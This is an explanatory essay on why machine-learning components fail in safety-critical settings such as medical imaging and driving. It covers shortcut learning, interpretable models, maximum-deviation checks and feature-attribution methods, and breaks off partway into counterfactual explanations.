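# Explaining and containing the failures of machine-learning models: interpretability and graceful degradation as evidence for safety

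## What a model failure is and what assurance asks

Machine learning is a way of making software by training it on examples instead of writing rules. Training produces a model, and any part of a larger system that gets its behaviour this way is a learned component. Carmakers use learned components to detect pedestrians, and hospitals use them to sort X-rays. All of them make mistakes, and engineers can't fix these mistakes in the usual way, by finding and correcting the faulty line of code. People who must justify using such a system rely on two bodies of work instead. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model errs. Engineers working on containment, an older tradition, assume the model will err and limit the damage with monitors, fallbacks and backups.

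*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee radiographs. A hospital is about to start using it. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a tag that the hospital puts on its films. As long as the tag and the disease occur together, the network answers correctly and scores well on tests, but it is likely to classify a healthy knee as arthritic if the film has the tag. The tag is a shortcut, also called a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

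That engineer is hypothetical (though the same researchers went on to plant such tags in real datasets), but the problem is real. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a network trained to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, partly because of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This shows only that a diagnostic model could exploit the same information. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* provides stronger evidence. In that study, researchers swapped the left/right markers between images of infected and uninfected patients. The models' predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the markers, and by more than when the researchers swapped random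 patches of the same size.

### How a learned component differs from written software

With written software, an engineer can state what each part should do and check the code against that statement. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that this car-safety standard assumes a complete specification, and that a learned component lacks one. The component's specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also stresses. No set of examples covers every input, and for some tasks, such as recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image, nobody could write the missing rules. Salay and colleagues suggest using partial rules where they exist, such as that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall, to screen out some false detections.

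A model failure also can't be traced to a faulty line of code. A neural network's behaviour is spread over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a slightly different training set can rearrange its internal structure arbitrarily. Even when everyone involved has done their job, the network makes errors at some rate. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Lab Manager, said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for error rates around one in a billion. If both figures count errors per decision, even 97 percent accuracy means an error rate about thirty million times too high.

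An error rate can mislead because it suggests that failures are random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) contrasts hardware parts, which fail at random and at measurable rates, with software, whose failures follow systematically from its design and can be removed only by changing that design. A learned component's errors also cluster. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), tested a network for collapsed lungs on films with and without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the network scored 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients without a drain have mostly not been treated yet, so the network was weakest where a hospital would most want its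 help, and a single average over all patients would have hidden this.

### From fault to harm

Engineers use separate words for the stages between a flaw in a system and somebody getting hurt. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the cause a fault, the incorrect internal state it produces an error, and the delivery of incorrect service to the user a failure. A fault is dormant while it produces no error. In the knee example, the fault lies in the training films, where the tag was correlated with the diagnosis. It can stay dormant for years on films from the same hospital, and a test set drawn from that hospital will not expose it.

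A failure is an output or action that departs from what the system was meant to do, whether or not harm follows. A wrong label on a healthy knee is a failure even if a doctor dismisses it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. A clinic that books surgery based on the classifier's output, without a radiologist looking at the film, is in a hazardous state before any patient has been harmed. The harm is the needless operation. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to occur with how bad the result would be.

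Standards use "fault" and "error" differently, so readers who compare documents should check how each one defines them. Khlaaf follows definitions in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which reverses the order in Avižienis and colleagues, where a fault causes an error.

ISO 26262 only counts hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which fits learned components badly. Salay and colleagues give the example of a driver who stops watching the road because the automated steering usually works so well. The driver is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. Another car standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this sort. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 separates gaps in the specification from limits in technical capability. A detector that misses pedestrians at its expected rate has a capability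 limit, though no part of it is broken.

### Three sources of error

Some errors start in the training data. The data may leave out conditions the system will meet, or the people who labelled the images may have misplaced or forgotten a box around an object. A model can also learn a shortcut from the data. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

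Other failures start in the model. Salay and colleagues list faults in the network's layout and in the learning algorithm, and they note that training can overfit, capturing incidental details of the examples. Training again on the same data can also produce a different model. The retrained version may therefore make different errors, and part of the earlier safety assessment may no longer apply.

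The remaining errors come from inputs unlike the training data, a difference known as distribution shift. For example, a sign detector trained on clear images may have to recognize a stop sign in a snowstorm. A medical model trained at a university hospital may be used at a hospital for military veterans, where conditions that were rare in the training data are common. Developers also create a shift when they train models in simulation because real examples of dangerous situations are scarce.

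Sorting failures by source is useful mainly because each source calls for a different repair, but some failures don't fit neatly under one source. The hospital tag is a defect in the data, but it causes wrong answers only when the inputs shift. Other errors involve no defect, because a camera cannot see what is behind a parked truck.

### What assurance asks, and who does the asking

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system behaves as intended in its setting. This evidence usually appears in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

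Khlaaf objects to the words "as intended" in discussions of safety, because a system can do exactly what its makers wanted and still hurt people. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a functional requirement says that an automated car must get into the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement would add that the car may not cross a lane boundary if doing so forces another road user to brake, speed up or corner harder than a set limit. A car could meet the functional requirement every time while cutting off cyclists. The objection seems right, and it means that evidence about a model's accuracy covers only part of what a safety case has to show.

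Explanations can supply some of the rest. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, written for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, gives them two uses. Looking back, an explanation should show what went wrong in a harmful decision, and why. Looking forward, it should help people predict harmful decisions and prevent them. The two uses call for different material. A local explanation concerns a single output, while a global one concerns the model as a whole. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, expects developers to need mostly global explanations, so that they can foresee bad behaviour and correct it, and accident investigators to need local ones. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, work this out for people outside the development team:

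| Who | When | Purpose | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before approval | Confidence, compliance | Global |
| Accident investigator | After the incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | Local and global |
| Clinician or other expert user | At the moment of decision | Confidence, control, challenge | Local and global |
| Driver or other end user | At the moment of decision | Consent, control, challenge | Local |
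| Patient or other affected person | At the moment of decision, or later in a legal dispute | Challenge | Local |

The researchers based the scheme on their experience with industry and regulators, and they say it would benefit from empirical study. They also doubt that explanations given on the road would help drivers much.

Their own example shows what looking forward can add. They compared two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. One was 86.5 percent accurate and the other 87.1 percent, so the test results gave a regulator almost no reason to prefer either. Scores for how much each input contributed showed that age and gender mattered more in the second network, while the first depended more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator could ask about that specific difference, though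 it does not prove the first network fairer or safer.

Explaining a failure after it happens is hard. An investigator wants to know what caused a particular crash, but *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a network's internal workings, mostly yields general claims about what a component does across many inputs. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a position paper on robots, argues that this mismatch comes mainly from researchers asking the wrong causal question, and less from weak methods.

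### Failing rarely and failing well

*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) divides the causes of model failure into lack of reliability and lack of robustness. Roughly, a reliable component seldom fails on the kind of input it was built for, while a robust one does not fail when something disturbs that input. For example, a robust stop-sign detector still finds the sign when it is tilted or poorly lit.

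*Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on machine learning in software products, defines robustness formally. For a model f and any two inputs x and x′, if the distance d(x, x′) is smaller than some ε, then f(x) = f(x′). Inputs that are close enough together must get the same output. No useful classifier obeys this rule everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two classes. The rule also means little until someone chooses d and ε, which determine which disturbances count and how large they may be. *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024) similarly says that testers should name the changes they test against and the drop in performance they will tolerate.

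Some sources do not separate reliability from robustness. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proposes treating a model's expected error on unseen inputs as a sum, with one term for robustness failures and another for everything else, but leaves measuring the robustness term to future work. *Safety* treats robustness as part of reliability. More important for assurance, the textbook chapter stresses that both properties concern how often a component fails and that neither limits the consequences of a failure. In an example it takes from Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if the tank does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that vents gas at high pressure makes even a thin-walled tank safe.

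The valve is a *fail-safe* design, which moves the system to a state where it can do little harm when something goes wrong. For most machines, that means stopping. But sometimes people's lives depend on a function continuing, as with a car's steering at motorway speed. A *fail-operational* design keeps that function going, for example through a second, independent steering channel. ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy at its highest risk level.

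*Graceful degradation* means losing function in planned steps instead of all at once. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes a model that loses one group of its inputs to a technical fault. A simpler model, trained without that group, then takes over. The simpler model may be less accurate, but its accuracy is known in advance, whereas nobody can say how far the main model's accuracy would drop if it kept running on corrupted data.

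*Resilience* is broader and means that a system loses only a limited amount of performance under a disturbance and then recovers it. A self-driving car might keep well away from an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and its developers might then collect images of that vehicle and retrain the detector. The US standards agency NIST wants reliable AI systems to withstand unexpected events and, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary."

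### Removing faults and tolerating them

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault removal, which reduces the number and severity of faults, from fault tolerance, which avoids failures while faults are still present. A system with a learned component needs both explanation, which mainly helps remove faults, and containment, which mainly helps tolerate them.

Suppose the engineer with the knee classifier discovers the tag. Cropping it out and retraining might not fix the classifier, even though the explanation is correct. In the chest X-ray study, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. If knee films are similar, most of the features that identify the hospital would remain after cropping, and the retrained network could use those instead. Explanation also helps only with faults that someone has found.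 *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the journal version of the chest X-ray study, reports that two departments of one hospital used different makes of scanner, which produced visibly different images. The researchers learned this only after looking through the films by hand.

A radiologist who reads every film that the classifier marks as arthritic will catch the healthy knee without knowing about the tag. The strength of containment is that it can work on failures nobody has explained. But this check takes the radiologist's time, and it misses arthritic knees marked healthy unless someone reads those films too.

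Automatic safeguards also have blind spots. The National Academies warn that a learned detector for unfamiliar inputs picks up only the features its training task required, so it can mistake an object that is new in some other respect for a familiar one. Designers can use an explanation of past errors to decide which conditions a monitor should detect. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Managing failures of machine learned elements* sets the objective of effectively mitigating every *identified* source of deviation in a learned component. It does not cover unidentified sources, and its practical guidance is listed as "To be determined."

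## Models simple enough to check by reading

A developer can avoid some hidden faults by choosing an *intrinsically interpretable* model, which people can read to see exactly how it reaches a prediction. A network like the one in the knee example instead needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour that a separate method produces after training. That explanation is faithful only if it describes what the network actually computes.

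Short decision trees are the most familiar readable models. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether a patient is over 65, and every path through the questions ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. A rule list is simpler still, a chain of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest, and that is the whole model. An algorithm called CORELS found it by minimizing

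(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

Additive models allow more detail. They have the form

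g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where each f is a curve for one feature, such as age. To score a patient, the model adds the heights of all the curves at that patient's values to a constant, β₀. The fixed function g relates this sum to the predicted probability. In a model of the risk of death, one extra point on the sum usually multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, is an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees. It can also include terms for pairs of features, which a reader sees as heat maps.

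### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.) But a rule-learning program in the same project produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

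Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would take away the care that had made them low-risk.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also got aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

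Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk for asthmatics, but this time an expert could fix it directly, by deleting the curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not push the predictions up or down overall. But deleting the asthma curve only makes the model ignore asthma. Redrawing it takes medical judgement, because most asthmatics in the records received intensive care, so the right height for the curve can't be worked out from the data.

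The same model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. According to the AAAS talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but the rule-learning program had produced no rule that revealed it.

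Testing would not have caught any of this, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that predicting that asthmatics do well raises the model's test score. The paper adds that a health insurer could use the unrepaired model, but a hospital could not use it to choose treatments. So a safety case for one use would not carry over to the other.

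In this case, readability did not reduce accuracy. The additive model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, both of which combine too many trees for anyone to read.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

Reading a model only works if the reader looks at the right part of it and recognizes the problem. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, automate some of this work. They compare a new model f with a reference model f₀ that people already trust, such as an established medical score or a device that a regulator has approved. They then compute the *maximum deviation*,

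max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

where D measures how far apart two outputs are and C, the certification set, contains every input the model might conceivably meet. C should include very unlikely inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, because harmful outputs often come from inputs nobody expected.

For two small trees, the search is exact. Suppose a trusted tree predicts a 5 percent risk of death for pneumonia patients under 65 and 30 percent for older ones. A new tree first asks about fever. It predicts 25 percent for anyone with a temperature of at least 40.5°C. Among the rest, it predicts 2 percent for those under 50 and 15 percent for those aged 50 or over. (These numbers are invented.) Each cell below gives the difference between the two predictions, in percentage points:

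| New tree | Trusted tree: under 65 (5%) | Trusted tree: 65 or over (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| High fever (25%) | 20 | 5 |
| No high fever, under 50 (2%) | 3 | No such patient |
| No high fever, 50 or over (15%) | 10 | 15 |

Each tree gives the same prediction everywhere within a leaf, so each pair of overlapping leaves has only one difference to compute. Five subtractions cover every possible patient, including kinds that appear in no dataset. The largest difference is 20 points, for patients under 65 with a high fever. The empty cell would have held 28 points, but that would have been a false alarm because no patient is both under 50 and over 65. In general, the number of comparisons is at most the number of leaves in one tree times the number in the other.

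Additive models are nearly as easy to check. If the features can vary independently within C and the reference is a tree, a computer can take one leaf at a time and find the highest and lowest point of each curve separately. The work grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas trying every combination of values would quickly become impossible.

A large deviation is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show that the new model is wrong. On a standard income dataset, Wei and colleagues used the search to find an odd dip in an EBM's curve for capital losses, which may be an artifact. In a simplified mortgage example, an EBM rated some applicants with very high debts far more favourably than the reference tree did, because they had requested preapproval. An expert might agree with the tree about these applicants. Elsewhere in the example, the tree gave everyone in a leaf the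 same approval probability, 0.652, while the EBM sensibly gave weaker applicants a lower one.

The method depends on a sound reference model, because it misses errors that the two models share. A trusted tree trained on the pneumonia records would probably contain the asthma pattern as well, so the two models would agree on it. Simple choices of C can also include impossible inputs, which inflate the result.

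A large neural network has no short list of leaves. In a common design, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear only among inputs that share the same on-off pattern. A thousand units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Many of these match no possible input, but finding which ones is a hard search. The network also mixes its features in every layer, so a computer can't maximize over them one at a time. Verification tools for networks exist, but Wei and colleagues note that they compare a single network with a constant, and that researchers have mostly tested them on small neighbourhoods around particular inputs.

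One might hope to replace the network with a readable approximation, f̂, and search that instead. If D obeys the triangle inequality, then

max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, f̂) + max D(f̂, f₀)

The last term is easy to compute when f̂ is a tree. The middle term is the largest difference between the approximation's output and the network's, and Wei and colleagues knew of no post-hoc method that guarantees an upper bound on it.

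### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin had already made a general argument from this gap between a model and its explanation. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be an equivalent model and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one input in ten. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start.

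An explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features, so agreement on predictions doesn't show how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A team with a black box and an explanation also has two models to debug.

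The argument is strong against simplified copies of a model, but it doesn't cover every kind of explanation, because a statement can be true of a model without reproducing all of it. For example, when researchers swapped the side markers on chest X-rays, the COVID-19 predictions changed. This showed that the predictions depended on the markers, even though the researchers couldn't read the networks.

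*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds by turning explanations into predictors and measuring how much accuracy is lost compared with the black box. The loss was small on the datasets it used. The paper also proves that one common kind of explanation is the best additive summary of a model when the features are independent. Features in medical records rarely are independent, and a small average loss doesn't show how bad the worst case is, which Wei and colleagues' middle term measures. A coding error during development also lends Rudin some support. It reversed the direction of every explanation from one method, and the researchers had to write a test to guard against it.

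### How much accuracy readable models cost

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

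Several recent comparisons support this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation of additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.919 for EBMs over 40 datasets, against 0.917 for each of two leading boosted-tree packages. The lead came from 16 synthetic datasets, and on the real ones the averages work out about level. More compact rule-based models trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

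*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screning* (2026) also tests *tabular foundation models*, large networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions on a new one without further training. The best of these networks scored 0.844, and an EBM scored 0.843. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while that network took more than 19 minutes.

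A broader benchmark gives a less comfortable picture. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates and set up a leaderboard that they keep updating. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce it as of autumn 2026, with 99 entries:

| Model | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, top of the list) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
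| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and ensembled) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model (tuned and ensembled) | 988 | 33.8% |

An ensembled entry combines the predictions of several differently tuned versions of one model. *Improvability*, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it, is how much lower the best method's error is than the given model's, averaged over the datasets. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated model wins. By that formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71 percent of datasets, and the top foundation model should beat the EBM on about 98 percent.

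These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. That gap can be reported as 1.7 points or as a 17 percent reduction in error, measured as distance from a perfect score. The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared. EBMs score close to boosted trees on the leaderboard, and most of the gap is between these two and foundation models, which hardly existed when Rudin wrote. TabArena also uses only datasets where a random split into training and test data is appropriate, so learning patterns like the asthma one improves a model's score. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from patterns that a hospital should not want a model to use.

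Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The evidence suggests that this ban would apply to the heart screening task but not to many others. Rudin's weaker proposal fits this evidence better. It would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Meeting this requirement would take some work. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a developer would have to try several. Methods that search for the smallest possible model were also markedly slower to train.

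### Where reading stops working

Caruana and colleagues' second case study shows that even a readable kind of model can have too many terms to check in practice. They trained the same kind of additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. It performed about as well as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had 4,456 terms, compared with 56 in the pneumonia model. At a minute per term, an expert would need more than 74 hours to look at them all.

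The researchers instead sorted the terms by their effect on a single patient and showed the top six. This explains individual predictions well. For example, one high-risk patient's list consisted mostly of drugs used in chemotherapy. But someone found the asthma problem because they could look over the whole model, and a harmful term that affects few patients could sit far down a list of thousands. A maximum-deviation search could help, since a computer would check the curves and pass only the extreme cases to an expert.

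Image and language models are hard to check by reading, partly because a single pixel or word has no fixed meaning. A doctor can make sense of a curve for age, but not of a curve for one pixel's brightness, because the same pixel may show bone in one X-ray and background in the next. The meaning of a word also depends on its context. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that designers can still build some interpretability into such networks, for instance by having them compare new cases with past ones. Concept-bottleneck language models are a similar attempt for text, and route part of their computation through concepts that people have named. Both designs still contain a large network that nobody can read from end to end. The knee classifier and the pedestrian detector are also image models, so their engineers have to rely on explanations produced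 after training.

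## Scoring which parts of the input drove a wrong answer

Nobody can follow the knee classifier's whole computation, but an engineer can still score how much each part of one film contributed to the output. The score for one part of the input is called its attribution.

A toy version of the classifier makes the main methods easy to compare. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The first, a, is 1 if the film shows a lesion, and the second, b, is 1 if the film has the hospital's tag. The output is

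f(a, b) = 0.2a + 0.7b + 0.1ab

and the classifier reports arthritis when the output is above 0.5. One patient's film has both a lesion and a tag, so the output is f(1, 1) = 1. The lesion comes from an old injury, so the diagnosis is wrong. The formula shows that the tag matters most. With a real network there is no such formula to look at, and the engineer has to learn this from the scores.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

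The simplest scores are the slopes of the output with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which together form the gradient. One backward pass through a network computes the slope for every pixel, so this method takes the least computation. At (1, 1), the lesion's slope is 0.2 + 0.1b = 0.3, and the tag's is 0.7 + 0.1a = 0.8.

A gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns no importance to the only feature. Image networks often behave like this. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) brightens a black image step by step into a photograph, and the network's output levels off long before the photograph is complete.

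Sundararajan and colleagues propose *integrated gradients*, which adds up the slopes along a straight line to the input x from a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of anything to detect:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For images, the baseline is often all black. In the toy example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α), where the lesion's slope is 0.2 + 0.1α. This slope averages 0.25 along the line, and the tag's slope averages 0.75. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 1 in this example. This property is called *completeness*. Plain gradients lack it (0.3 and 0.8 add up to 1.1).

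In practice, engineers approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, computing a gradient at each. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points. Engineers can check the approximation by adding points until the scores add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires. This check can't show that the baseline was a good choice, because completeness holds for every baseline.

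### LIME's local surrogate

LIME only needs the model's outputs, so it also works on models without useful gradients, such as large collections of decision trees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to fit a small readable model around a single input. LIME divides the input into parts that a person would recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes thousands of copies with random parts removed or greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimizing

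Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts z kept. The weight π(z) is smaller for copies that differ more from the original, and Ω(g) limits how many parts g may use. The coefficients of g are the scores.

The toy film has only four possible copies. If they all count equally, the best fit gives 0.25 to the lesion and 0.75 to the tag. If each missing part halves a copy's weight, the scores become 0.267 and 0.767, and as the weights fall faster, the scores approach the slopes, 0.30 and 0.80. So the scores depend partly on how quickly the weights fall, which the user has to choose.

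With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, and one from an image network in about ten minutes. In one of their examples, a classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those posts were about atheism.

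LIME can miss a shortcut that isn't in any one part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches won't explain why. The two makes of scanner in the chest X-ray study could cause the same problem if the difference between them affects the whole film.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's costs or winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to divide a prediction among features, under the name SHAP. The idea is to switch the features on one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

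φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The number of features is d, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

In the toy example, the two features can be added in two orders. If the lesion comes first, it adds 0.2 and the tag then adds 0.8. If the tag comes first, it adds 0.7 and the lesion then adds 0.3. The averages are 0.25 for the lesion and 0.75 for the tag, the same as for integrated gradients. The two methods disagree on some other functions. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

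Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given value function v, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, absent features score zero, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights instead of weights chosen by the user.

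The drawback is that an exact calculation takes a lot of computation. It needs v for every set of features, which means 1,024 sets for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Programs therefore sample some of the orders. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network if every pixel of a 100 × 100 image counts as a feature.

### How a baseline can hide the shortcut

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so a baseline value has to replace it. So far that value has been zero. Suppose the engineer instead uses a typical healthy film from the same hospital, which seems a sensible baseline. Every film there has the tag, so this baseline is (0, 1). Its output is 0.7, which leaves only 0.3 to explain. The lesion gets 0.30 and the tag gets 0, because the tag is the same in both films. The explanation no longer shows the shortcut, even though the model and the input are the same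 as before.

Both results are correct. The first compares the patient's film with a healthy film that has no tag, and the second compares it with a healthy film that has one. But a reader who sees only the second result and isn't told its baseline would conclude that the classifier used only the lesion.

Even an all-zero baseline can mislead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no credit for the prediction of high risk. Likewise, a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels. Metal usually looks white on an X-ray, so a white baseline can hide a metal token that a black one would reveal.

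Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it still depends on their mix. If a share p of the healthy reference films have the tag, the tag's average score is 0.75(1 − p), so the more common the shortcut is among the reference films, the less important it appears.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP differently, with v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that match the patient's values for the features in S. Suppose half the films have both a lesion and a tag, and the other half have neither. Each then reveals the other, so the lesion and the tag get 0.25 each. They would get the same scores from a model that ignored the lesion, f = b. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) applied this version of SHAP to a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features, and the other seven got credit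 too.

| Method | Reference | Lesion | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | Healthy film, no tag | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | Healthy film with tag | 0.30 | 0 |
| Shapley, averaged | Healthy films, half with tag | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| Shapley, matching inputs | Films where lesion and tag always occur together | 0.25 | 0.25 |

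Programs often avoid the last problem by treating features as independent, but they then run the model on combinations of features that may never occur in the data, such as a lesion without a tag. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they want researchers to report them along with the scores. In a safety case, the report should include results from several baselines. An engineer who suspects a shortcut can pick a baseline without it, but one who has never noticed the tag may find a baseline that exposes the problem only by luck.

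### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual input is the smallest change to x that alters the output in a chosen way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds it by minimizing

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

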